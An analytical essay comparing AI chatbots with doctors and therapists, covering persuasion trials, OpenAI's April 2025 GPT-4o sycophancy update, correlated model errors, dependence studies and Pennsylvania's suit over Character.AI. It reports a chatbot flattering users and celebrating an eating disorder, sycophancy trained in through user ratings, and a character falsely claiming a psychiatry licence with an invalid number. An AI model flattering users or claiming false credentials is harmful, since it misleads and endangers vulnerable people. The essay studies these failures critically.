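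The GMC also tells doctors to accommodate patients who want a relative or friend to take part in the discussion. A companion can remember what the doctor said, ask what the patient is too shy to ask, and notice that the patient is agreeing out of politeness. A companion can do all this without medical knowledge, but may be no better than the patient at checking 37 claims, which requires it. A chatbot does give companions one advantage, a complete transcript. The GMC has to ask doctors to let patients record a consultation, whereas anyone with access to a chat can show it to a sister or a pharmacist afterwards.

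Like patients, participants in the trials could object, and they could end the conversation after the second exchange. But the AI made 37 claims over a median of six exchanges, or about six per message, compared with two from the restricted AI. A listener can reasonably question two claims before moving on. At a minute each, checking all 37 would take more than twice as long as the typical conversation.

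### Limits on length and pace

A doctor who is short of time tells the patient less. The UK Supreme Court responded to the complaint that consultations are too short to discuss every risk by saying that the law must make even hurried doctors "pause and engage". An AI isn't short of time, so it may need the opposite rule, a limit on how much it tells people and how fast.

The trials suggest that limiting the number of claims an AI makes would reduce persuasion but leave much of it. Going from 37 claims to 12 reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points, but it still moved opinions by roughly 10 points, about as much as a coached champion debater. Hackenburg and colleagues plotted persuasion against the logarithm of the number of claims, so each halving should reduce persuasion by about the same amount. The drop from 37 to 12 is about 1.6 halvings (log₂(37/12)), or 2.6 points per halving. If that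 pattern continued, a limit of 6 claims would still leave an effect of about 7 points.

The limits were also hard to enforce. The models followed instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers reset the target every day. If *E* is the desired average length, *p* the share of conversations already collected and *M* their average length, the next target is

(*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*).

If the desired average is 51 words and the 40 percent of conversations already collected average 60, the next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words. This gets the average right for an experiment, but an individual user may still receive a very long message. To prevent this, a developer would need a hard cut-off or a second program to shorten the reply.

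A short answer need not leave out what matters when the asker faces a known decision. The warning that Nadine Montgomery needed fits into 44 words:

> Because you have diabetes, there is nearly a one in ten chance that the baby's shoulders will get stuck during a vaginal birth. This is an emergency and can injure you or the baby. A planned caesarean avoids it and carries very little risk.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offers some evidence that an AI can be more concise without becoming harder to understand. Raters judged 68.0 percent of sessions with a concise AI comprehensible at every step, compared with 66.3 percent for the standard version. However, 5.2 percent of the concise sessions combined high usefulness with lower reliability, and none of the standard ones did.

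*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations led people to accept more of the model's answers, both correct and incorrect, and to ask fewer follow-up questions. Yet one participant complained that one-sentence answers "felt incomplete", which is a fair complaint because an answer without reasons gives the reader nothing to examine.

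In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) gave 24 people short writing tasks and six deliberately inconvenient chatbots. One replied in a single sentence, and another showed its text for only 15 seconds at a time. All six made the tasks longer and more laborious, though people also felt the finished writing was more their own. Before the study, Chen and Gero had dropped designs with long waits because they seemed likely to feel punitive.

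In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), people judged answers that arrived after 9 to 20 seconds more thoughtful than those that arrived after 2 seconds. So a pause meant to give the asker time to think could backfire by making the answer seem more authoritative.

These drawbacks are hard to justify for someone who wants to learn how childbirth works, and a tight limit would give the answerer even more discretion over what to leave out. The case for a limit is stronger when a chatbot recommends something, especially something its developer profits from. The chatbot could give the material facts about each option in a short first reply and add more only when the asker requests it. That would restore some of her ability to object, since she could question each point before the next one arrived. It would not limit how much the chatbot tells her in total,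 because she could continue for as long as she liked, whereas the trials stopped after ten exchanges.

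## The April 2025 GPT-4o update: one change in every conversation at once

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users. The company withdrew the update within days. It explained the failure in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April, and in more detail three days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It watched the early reactions over the weekend, and by Sunday there were clear problems with the model's behavior. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

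OpenAI says that besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, repeats an example from Bloomberg. A user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations to celebrate hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT offered "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew."

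ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the update. Not all of them will have used the new version before OpenAI withdrew it, but a doctor who starts flattering patients can affect at most a few thousand people. ChatGPT now has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026).

### What OpenAI changed and what its tests missed

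OpenAI trains its models on several scores at once, including scores for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

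OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main training score, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made this worse. OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't estimate how much the ratings contributed, so the incident doesn't prove that thumbs-up training alone produces a sycophantic model. But it fits what Williams and colleagues found with simulated users five months earlier.

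The new version did well on OpenAI's standard test questions and in an A/B test, in which a small share of users try the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. But the A/B test relied on thumbs-up ratings, users' preferences between answers and how much people used the model. A model trained partly to win approval should do well on a test that measures approval, whether or not its answers are good.

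Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of the checks before release measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the favourable numbers and released the update. It has since called this the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let worries about a model's behaviour block a release even when the numbers look good, and sometimes to try new models on volunteers before release.

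### Errors that don't cancel

Medicine relies on many doctors, whose mistakes are partly independent. When Christopher Rogers failed to warn Maree Whitaker about the risk to her good eye, another surgeon might have been warning his own patients.

Suppose that each adviser's error varies around zero with variance σ², the average squared size of the error. Let ρ be the correlation between any two advisers' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The average of *n* advisers' errors then has variance

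σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*].

The formula comes from adding up *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of ρσ², and dividing by *n*². With 100 advisers, the variance of the average is 0.01σ² if ρ is 0, but 0.604σ² if ρ is 0.6. Adding more advisers would hardly help in the second case, because the variance cannot fall below ρσ², which is 0.6σ². The average of 100 advisers with a correlation of 0.6 has the same variance as the average of about 1.7 independent ones (1/0.604).

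This averaging matters for the population, though it doesn't help an individual patient who sees only one doctor. Suppose each adviser has a 10 percent chance of picking up some harmful habit. Among 100 independent doctors, about ten will have it, and it is practically impossible that most of them will. If everyone consults the same AI, there is a 90 percent chance that nobody gets the harmful advice and a 10 percent chance that everybody does. The expected number of victims is the same in both cases. The shared AI is worse if the harm grows disproportionately when it happens to everyone at once, for instance by filling the hospitals. It may be better if a mistake on that scale is easier to notice and correct.

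Doctors aren't fully independent either, because they study the same textbooks and pick up habits from each other. The professional standard under which Montgomery lost in Scotland in effect protected a doctor if enough other doctors made the same omission.

### Asking a second AI

Somebody who doubts one chatbot can ask another. If each is wrong with probability *p*, both are wrong with probability

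*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

If two chatbots each err 10 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both err 1 percent of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, both err 6.4 percent of the time. The second chatbot is then wrong in 64 percent of the cases where the first is wrong, so it misses most of the mistakes it was supposed to catch.

Two 2026 papers measured how strongly language models' errors correlate. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 small models to estimate quantities that nobody could simply look up. Each model answered each of the 529 questions about 350 times. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two answers was better. Their judges included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies.

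| Pair of answers | Correlation of errors | Both wrong, if each errs 10 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Same small model, asked twice (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.91 | 9.2% |
| Two different small models (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.59 | 6.3% |
| Two of the three leading models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 6.0% |
| A leading model and a small one (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.07 | 1.6% |

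The last column applies the formula above, but only as an illustration in the first two rows, where the correlation concerns the size of numerical errors.

The three leading models were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Each model made only about 30 mistakes in 400 comparisons, so the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.42 to 0.68. On a second set of 300 comparisons, the correlation was 0.60.

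Regenerating an answer with the same model is nearly useless as a check. Fortuna and Bertalanič calculate that thirty answers from one model are equivalent to about 1.1 independent answers, because on certain questions the model errs in the same direction nearly every time. They also let copies of a model read each other's answers and revise their own. After three rounds the copies disagreed 93 percent less, but the error they shared had barely changed. An observer might have mistaken their growing agreement for evidence that the answers were correct.

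Two advisers who are both wrong can still help the asker if they contradict each other, because she then knows that something is wrong. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer. In a collection of 71 models, this happened 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random choice among the wrong answers. In another collection, of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. (The 60 percent is a rate of agreement among errors and doesn't correspond to a ρ of 0.6.) More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when different companies had built them.

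*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a higher figure for legal questions, 87 percent. For nearly every question, at least one of its 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote was right only 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model.

A second opinion has to be accurate as well as independent. The 0.07 in the table suggests pairing a leading model with a small one, but the small models were right only about two thirds of the time. When Hossain and colleagues let a mixture of leading and small models vote, the majority was right in 91.5 percent of cases, slightly less often than the majority of the three leading models alone.

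None of these studies tested flattery or conversations with patients. But Cheng and colleagues found flattery widespread among 11 popular models, so someone flattered by one chatbot should not expect another to flatter them much less.

### Asking a doctor as well

A human second opinion seems to be more independent. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) compared physicians with five language models on 2,133 written cases. Individual physicians failed to list the correct diagnosis 49 percent of the time, and groups of five failed 22 percent of the time. When a model missed the diagnosis, a single physician named it in 30 to 38 percent of cases, depending on the model. The models' wrong diagnoses tended to match each other more than they matched the physicians' wrong diagnoses.

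Physicians miss the diagnosis in 62 to 70 percent of the cases that a model has missed, compared with 49 percent overall, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.3 between their errors. If the same correlation held for advisers who each err 10 percent of the time, both would be wrong in 3.7 percent of cases. That is lower than the rate for two chatbots but well above the 1 percent expected if the errors were independent. But these models date from 2023 and 2024, and the editors of the collection may have favoured instructive cases over everyday ones.

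The second adviser also has to answer before hearing what the first one said. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial, in which a model that answered after the clinician repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48 percent of cases, compared with 3 percent when it answered first. Incorrect AI recommendations also swayed physicians in another trial the paper cites, lowering their accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points despite 20 hours of training in how to use AI. A patient who begins an appointment with "ChatGPT thinks it's my gallbladder" may therefore get a less independent second opinion.

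Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to measure how often clinicians and a model err on the same cases before adopting the model. Clinicians would record their diagnoses without seeing the model's, the hospital would run the model on the same cases, and an evaluator would count the cases that both got wrong. In their invented example, the clinicians err in 9.5 percent of cases and the model in 7.5 percent. If the errors were independent, both would err in 0.71 percent of cases, but the hospital finds that both err in 1.5 percent. An overall accuracy score would not reveal this. The measurement needs a lot of data, though. At these error rates, a clinician-model pair with independent errors would pass their suggested test only 3 percent of the time with 1,000 cases and 60 percent with 20,000.

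### Withdrawing an answerer within days

The same centralisation that spread the flattery let OpenAI end it about five days after the release began. Medicine removes harmful drugs far more slowly. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, found a median of six years between the first report of an adverse reaction and the drug's first withdrawal in any country, or three years for drugs launched after 1960. Only 43 of the 462 drugs were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in just one country. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* examined 95 drugs withdrawn because of deaths and found that 16 stayed on sale in some countries after at least two others had withdrawn them.

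Regulators have reasons to hesitate before withdrawing a drug. Most of the 462 withdrawals were based on case reports, which describe individual patients and often can't show that the drug caused the harm. Withdrawal can also deprive other patients of a drug that works. OpenAI's decision was easier because it could go back to a version that did nearly everything the new one did.

The fault was also easy to notice. A model that encouraged only 2 percent of its users to drink, like the one Williams and colleagues trained, could have gone unnoticed for much longer than a weekend. Restoring the old version removed only the extra flattery. The old version was still somewhat sycophantic, and restoring it could not undo anything people had done on the updated model's advice.

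OpenAI alone decided to withdraw the update, days after users' approval had persuaded it to go ahead with the release. Drug regulators, by contrast, can revoke a licence against the manufacturer's wishes. Quick withdrawal also doesn't work for models that people have downloaded, since the developer can't take back the copies.

### Reviewing conversations in aggregate

Medicine has methods for spotting harmful care across a country. Researchers at Imperial College London check English hospital records every month for unusually high death rates in 122 diagnoses and procedures. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* describes their method, which keeps a running total of the evidence that mortality has risen. The system has sent alerts to hospitals since 2007, and it soon helped trigger the investigation of Stafford Hospital, which found severe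 failings in emergency care.

Hospital records show who died, but usually not what a doctor failed to mention. They would show that Whitaker went blind, but not that Rogers hadn't told her about the risk. An AI developer, by contrast, can search millions of transcripts for the same omission, but the transcripts rarely show what happened to the users afterwards.

Anthropic published a review of this kind, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. An automatic classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9 percent of conversations overall, but in 38 percent of those about spirituality and 25 percent of those about relationships. Medical authorities could not produce such figures for what doctors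 tell patients in private.

Small changes in ChatGPT's behavior can be detected quickly because it has so many conversations. If an update raised the share of harmful replies from 1 percent to 1.5 percent, a reviewer would need about 7,700 conversations from before the update and as many from after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the 5 percent significance level. A doctor who sees 25 patients a day would take more than a year to hold 7,700 consultations. ChatGPT in April 2025 would have had that many conversations in about ten seconds, even if each weekly user had only one a week.

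A reviewer still has to recognise a harmful reply. If the reviewer is a language model, correlated errors are a problem here too. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrate models weaker than themselves, because they mark shared mistakes as correct. The effect was stronger when the same company had built both models. A developer that uses a closely related model to review its chatbot may therefore miss the faults the two share.

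### Changing only what the asker says

Researchers can sometimes test how much doctors give in to patients. Kwan, Boone and colleagues (2022), in *Do private providers give patients what they demand*, sent actors to 200 private clinics in Kenya. Each actor played the mother of a small child at home with watery diarrhoea. At about half the clinics she asked for albendazole, a deworming drug, and at the others for amoxicillin, an antibiotic, neither of which the child needed. Clinics gave albendazole in 34 percent of visits where she asked for it and 3 percent of those where she didn't. Asking for amoxicillin made no clear difference.

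So doctors can be sycophantic too, at least about some drugs. But each clinic received only one visit, so the experiment shows how the clinics behaved as a group, not whether a particular doctor gave in. Testing that would require the same actor to return to the same doctor many times with the same story and a different request, and the doctor would recognise her by the second visit.

A model with its memory feature off starts each conversation afresh, so a tester can ask it 1,000 times whether a herbal remedy works, mentioning each time that the asker hopes so, then 1,000 more times mentioning that she doubts it. If 62 percent of the answers to hopeful askers are yes, compared with 50 percent of the answers to doubtful ones, the gap is 12 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points. Since nothing else differed, the stated opinion must have caused the gap. Whether the remedy works can't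 depend on what the asker hopes, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer. This makes the method useful for factual questions that have no reliable answer key. It is less suitable for questions such as whether to have an operation, where the patient's wishes should affect the advice.

Testers can change other things in the same way. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) describes tests of 15 models on pairs of clinical notes, one with an error and one without. Some models found the relevant passage but still gave both notes the same verdict, which an overall accuracy score can hide. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) turned mistakes from medical conversations into fixed questions that can be reused, and put them to 12 models. Newer models passed some questions that older ones had failed.

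OpenAI could have run a test like the one with the herbal remedy before it released the GPT-4o update. The test would probably have caught flattery this general, but it would have been less likely to catch flattery aimed at only a certain kind of user, unless the testers also varied the asker's background and the model's memories of her. Outsiders can run these tests once a model is public, but they need the developer's permission to run them earlier.

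## Five days of advice: what repeated conversations did to users

Tests of this kind compare single answers, but many people go back to a chatbot day after day. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days, for a total of 4,960 conversations. They set a topic for each day, such as the values that matter in a relationship, someone who drains the participant's energy, or a difficult conversation the participant has been putting off.

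Participants were randomly assigned to three groups, each with a different chatbot. The first group's chatbot started afresh every day, the second's received a summary of earlier conversations, and the third's received a profile based on a long questionnaire about personality, values, health and recent life events, which all participants had filled in beforehand. This design separates the effect of getting used to a chatbot from the effect of the chatbot having information about the user.

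### Repetition and personalisation

After each conversation, participants picked one of seven pictures to show how close they felt to the chatbot. The average choice moved by 0.15 of a picture per day, about equally in all three groups. The table gives this and other daily measures as effect sizes, which are changes divided by a standard deviation.

| Daily measure | Change per session | Extra change with memory | Extra change with questionnaire |
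|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | 0.19 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| Depth or intimacy of the conversation | 0.12 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Usefulness of the chatbot | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Willingness to act on its advice | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

All four changes per session were statistically significant. Of the extra changes, only the 0.05 was significant, and barely (p = 0.046). The questionnaire group started out less willing to act on the advice than the group without personalisation, then partly caught up. The memory group also started lower, although the chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. Instructing the chatbot to personalise may therefore have put people off, whatever information it had about them.

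These effect sizes make the changes look larger than they were, because Akbulut and colleagues divided them by the residual variation within participants rather than the variation between participants. Closeness rose by 0.6 points on the picture scale from the first day to the fifth, which is about a third of the standard deviation between participants, judging by the published standard errors. Part of the rise in depth may also come from the topics, which in the researchers' numbering run from ideals on the first day to an old hurt on the fourth.

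Memory may have made people share more without noticing. A program counted the opinions, feelings, experiences and facts about themselves that participants disclosed, and the count rose faster in the memory group. Yet these participants did not report sharing more than the others did.

After the last session, the researchers measured reliance by asking people to list uses for a paperclip, with a bonus for valid ones. An assistant offered ten plausible suggestions and ten supposedly impossible ones, such as extending a wifi signal. Personalisation made no significant difference to how many impossible suggestions people accepted (effect sizes of 0.05 with memory and 0.07 with the questionnaire). On average, the memory group accepted about half a suggestion more from the plausible ten than the group without personalisation, but the researchers had not planned that comparison. I don't find this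 very reassuring, because someone who ignores bad advice about paperclips may still take bad advice about a marriage.

Personalisation also had no significant effect on whether people regretted what they had told the chatbot (0.08 and 0.13). The researchers measured reliance and regret only once, at the end, so they could not tell whether repetition had changed either.

### Turning to people for advice

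After the five days, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for personal advice than asking any of the people on the list. On a seven-point scale, adjusted for earlier answers, their comfort was 0.62 points lower with friends than with the chatbot, 0.66 lower with experts such as therapists, and 1.26 lower with acquaintances. Akbulut and colleagues report that comfort with human advisers fell in the memory group and the group without personalisation, but not in the questionnaire group. By the end, the questionnaire group was 0.30 points more comfortable with experts than the group without personalisation.

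They suggest that a chatbot with a file on the user feels like a machine, whereas one that remembers yesterday's conversation feels more like a person and so competes with people. But this doesn't explain why comfort also fell among users whose chatbot remembered nothing.

The fall in comfort is the most worrying result of the trial, but the evidence for it is weak. Every group used a chatbot, so five days of thinking about people who had hurt or drained them might have had the same effect without one. The wording of the question also changed. Participants rated chatbots such as ChatGPT or Gemini beforehand, and the one they had just used afterwards.

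*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) partly supplies the missing comparison. In the experiment, 625 ChatGPT users were paid to give up AI assistants, about half for two weeks and the rest for one day. Loneliness fell by a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the two-week group also saw more people in person. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some wrote that without it they had asked relatives or colleagues for help. The effect was larger for people with older accounts, but not for heavier daily users.

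Participants knew which group they were in, and 26 percent of the one-day group did not complete the final survey, compared with 14 percent of the two-week group. Zhao and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for this difference, but it could still explain part of an effect this small. They found no effect on mood or general well-being.

The evidence on emotional dependence is mixed. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) reports that the heaviest users in a four-week trial ended up lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, but people who are becoming lonelier may also chat more. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial that randomly assigned 183 people to daily chats with an AI companion or to word games. The chats had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships with other people.

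### How often people followed the advice

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of those who had discussed such a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. So did 59.5 percent of a comparison group who had only talked about a hobby, which suggests that some people say yes to this question easily. When the chatbot had personal information about the user, 77.7 percent said they had followed its advice, compared with 73.6 percent when it did not.

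People were not much more careful when more was at stake. More than 60 percent reported following advice that would have had serious consequences or been hard to undo.

The advice did users no measurable good compared with chatting about a hobby. People who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group immediately afterwards. By the follow-up, the groups no longer differed, and both had returned roughly to where they started. Luettgau and colleagues studied a single conversation per person, so their results don't rule out that regular advice helps or harms people.

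### Three weeks of flattery

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran a longer trial with 1,364 Americans. Most of them held twelve conversations over three weeks with a chatbot that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them, and the rest had no chatbot. The conversations were about questionable plans, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where agreement could do harm.

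Everyone who used a chatbot could compare it with their friends and family as a source of advice. The gap in favour of friends and family was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale among users of the sycophantic chatbot than among users of the neutral one, an effect size of 0.19. This effect size is scaled by differences between people, so it isn't comparable with the 0.19 for closeness in the DeepMind trial. Satisfaction with real-life social contact averaged 5.51 among users of the sycophantic chatbot and 5.70 among users of the neutral one, an effect size of 0.20.

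People who used the sycophantic chatbot were a little less satisfied with their friends, but it had no significant effect on how much time they spent with others, how well they felt other people understood them, or how willing they were to admit that they might be wrong.

The chatbots had no memory of earlier conversations, but people still felt better understood by both the neutral and the sycophantic chatbot as the weeks went by. This fits the DeepMind result that closeness can grow without memory.

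### One consent, many conversations

A judge who applied consent law to these conversations might find nothing wrong with any of them. In the DeepMind trial, participants rated the chatbot's behaviour as equally appropriate on all five days while they grew closer to it. Single answers can also be good. Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (*When AI Gives Advice*, 2026) asked people with experience of advising others, such as teachers and fitness coaches, to compare replies to posts from a self-discipline forum. They ranked the answers of two OpenAI models above the forum's most popular replies, without knowing who had written each one.

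Consent law deals with what a doctor told a patient before a particular procedure, and damages depend on whether the patient would have chosen differently if she had known more. Suppose a woman talks to a chatbot about her marriage every evening, and each conversation makes her 2 percent less likely to take her next worry to her sister. A warning about any one conversation would not have given her a good reason to skip it. But after fifty evenings she is 36 percent as likely to take a worry to her sister as she was at the start (0.98^50).

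The 2 percent figure is invented, and nobody has shown that such effects compound. In Ibrahim's trial, the shift towards the sycophantic chatbot appeared early and then persisted. If the drift levels off, the problem is smaller than the calculation suggests, though a court still couldn't trace the drift to one conversation.

Rare mistakes add up over repeated conversations. Luettgau and colleagues filtered the chatbot's replies during their trial, and estimated that without the filter 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen a potentially harmful reply. That is a risk of about 1 percent per conversation. If the risk were the same every day and independent between days, someone who had one of these conversations daily for a year would have a 97 percent chance of seeing at least one such reply.

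Before the woman's first conversation, the developer could warn her, as a surgeon would before an operation, that people in a trial became slightly less satisfied with their friends over three weeks. She could reasonably decide to carry on. The developer could ask for her consent again every month, but by then the conversations might have changed her standards. After five days, participants in the DeepMind trial found it more acceptable to share intimate information with an AI (by 0.74 points) and to have one as a friend (by 0.47 points). Perhaps they had learned that their earlier worries were unfounded, or perhaps they had merely got used to it, and a developer could not tell which from their renewed consent.

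### Medicine has long relationships too

Besides obtaining consent for each procedure, doctors can guard against harm that builds up over repeated treatment. One night's dose of a benzodiazepine, a type of sleeping pill, seldom harms a healthy adult, but months of nightly doses can make a patient dependent. Doctors therefore usually prescribe these pills for a few weeks and then review the patient, which protects her better than a fuller explanation of each tablet would. This works because the patient has to go back to a doctor when the pills run out, whereas a chatbot's user can start another conversation without anyone's permission.

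A family doctor may know a patient for thirty years, and nobody expects the relationship to end when the patient gets better, so a long relationship is not a fault in itself. But most patients see their doctor a few times a year, and the shortage of appointments unintentionally limits how dependent they become.

Psychotherapy is a closer comparison, because the conversation is the treatment. Therapists expect clients to become attached to them, and the attachment can help. Their profession has rules to stop the attachment from taking over the client's life, and an assistant could follow some of these rules better than others.

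Boundaries are the easiest to copy. A therapist must not become a client's lover or business partner, and ordinarily avoids becoming a friend. A developer can train an assistant not to claim that it loves or misses the user, and an auditor can check transcripts for such claims. But the weekly appointment is also a boundary, and it gives the client six days to try things out with other people. A developer could impose a daily limit, but that would be worse for a person who is desperate at three in the morning and has nobody to call. Therapists are unavailable at that hour mostly because they need to sleep, so their absence isn't always good for the client.

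A therapist should also notice when a client has come to depend on the sessions, and help her manage without them. An assistant that forgets each conversation can't recognise a user's fortieth conversation about the same quarrel with her sister. An assistant with memory could ask whether she has talked to her sister yet, and suggest that she do so before they discuss the quarrel again. This is a reason to give assistants memory. In the DeepMind trial, memory did not make people feel closer to the chatbot, though five days may be too short to tell.

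Many therapists discuss their cases with a supervisor, who can notice when the work has stopped progressing or the relationship has become too close. The supervisor usually depends on the therapist's account. A reviewer of an assistant could read every word, if the user agreed, but would have to follow the same user over months to notice similar problems. Reviews that grade conversations one at a time, like the one Anthropic published, can measure how common flattery is but can miss that a user is gradually giving up her friends.

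The rule on ending treatment is the hardest to transfer. Therapists should stop when the client no longer benefits, prepare her for the ending, and refer her elsewhere if she still needs help. This depends on the professional being able to end the relationship. An assistant can close a conversation, but the user can immediately open another, and if the developer closes her account, she can go to a competitor that may be worse for her. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without labels, 54.6 percent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

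Companies do end these relationships, but for their own reasons. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites research on users of Replika, a companion chatbot, who felt intense loss when the company abruptly changed or withdrew it. A therapist who retires normally gives clients notice and helps them find someone else. A developer could do the same before replacing a chatbot that people confide in, even if it cannot judge when each user is ready to stop.

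## Pennsylvania v Character Technologies: applying a medical licensing law to a chatbot

Doctors and therapists have a strong reason to follow their profession's rules, because a state can revoke their licence to practise. On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania's medical board sued Character Technologies, which runs chatbots, under the state's licensing law. It was apparently the first such suit by a state board. The chatbot had no licence to revoke, so the board asked the court to order the company to stop.

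Character Technologies runs Character.AI, a website and app where users invent characters for other people to talk to. A language model generates the characters' words. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), the service has more than 20 million monthly users, who have created over 18 million characters. A state investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and found many characters. He chose one called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

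The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. The chatbot mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked if it could assess whether medication might help, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It claimed that it had studied at Imperial College London, had practised for seven years and was a registered psychiatrist in Britain. After he asked about Pennsylvania, it claimed to be licensed there too, mentioned a stint in Philadelphia, and gave the number PS306189, which is not a valid Pennsylvania medical licence.

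By 17 April 2026 users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times. It's unclear from that figure how many people were involved, or how many of them wanted help rather than a story. But Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act forbids anyone without a valid licence from practising medicine or offering to, and the board can seek an injunction (a court order to stop) without showing that anyone was injured, whereas Maree Whitaker could win damages only after she had lost her sight.

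The board wants the court to stop the company's chatbots "from engaging in the unlawful practice of medicine and surgery", Fortune (2026) reported. Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro's administration also announced that it was seeking a preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case continued.

Emilie may have been playing along, since the investigator's questions encouraged it to say yes. Other chatbots do the same. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* (White, 2026) describes a test of popular companion and role-playing chatbots by the news organisation Spotlight PA. Chatbots on five sites gave a false Pennsylvania licence number when the reporter prompted them. Where a site had no suitable character, the reporter wrote a description to create a doctor. The test shows that these chatbots will back up a false identity when someone asks,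 but not how often they mislead people who never asked for a doctor.

### The company's defence

Engadget's *Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors* quotes a Character.AI spokesperson who declined to discuss the lawsuit but said that users create the characters, which are fictional and meant for entertainment. Every chat carries a notice that the character is not a real person and that users should treat everything it says as fiction. The company also warns users not to rely on characters for professional advice.

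This defence has some merit. An actor who plays a psychiatrist isn't practising medicine, and a user who wants to act out a hospital drama needs characters who claim to be doctors. But people who watch a play don't describe their own symptoms to the actor. Emilie's description cast the user as the patient, and a user who wondered whether the notice was true could ask the chatbot, as the investigator did. The chatbot would then contradict the notice and give a licence number as proof.

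A disclaimer can also lower people's trust without making them harder to influence, as Cheng and colleagues found when they told people that a reply came from an AI.

The state argues that the company practised medicine because its chatbot presented itself as a licensed doctor and used the title "psychiatrist". If the court agrees, disclaimers may not protect companies whose chatbots claim credentials, according to the National Law Review's *When an AI Chatbot Calls Itself a Doctor* (2026).

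### No ruling, and a bankruptcy

The suit was still pending on 18 August, when Nath, Quinn and Humphries (2026) published *AI Chatbot's Medical Claims Highlight Enforcement Risks*. *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026), the law firm Holland & Knight's 9 November review of the case, mentioned no ruling.

By then Character Technologies had filed for bankruptcy. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Earlier that year, the company and Google had agreed to settle several lawsuits by families who said their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the service.

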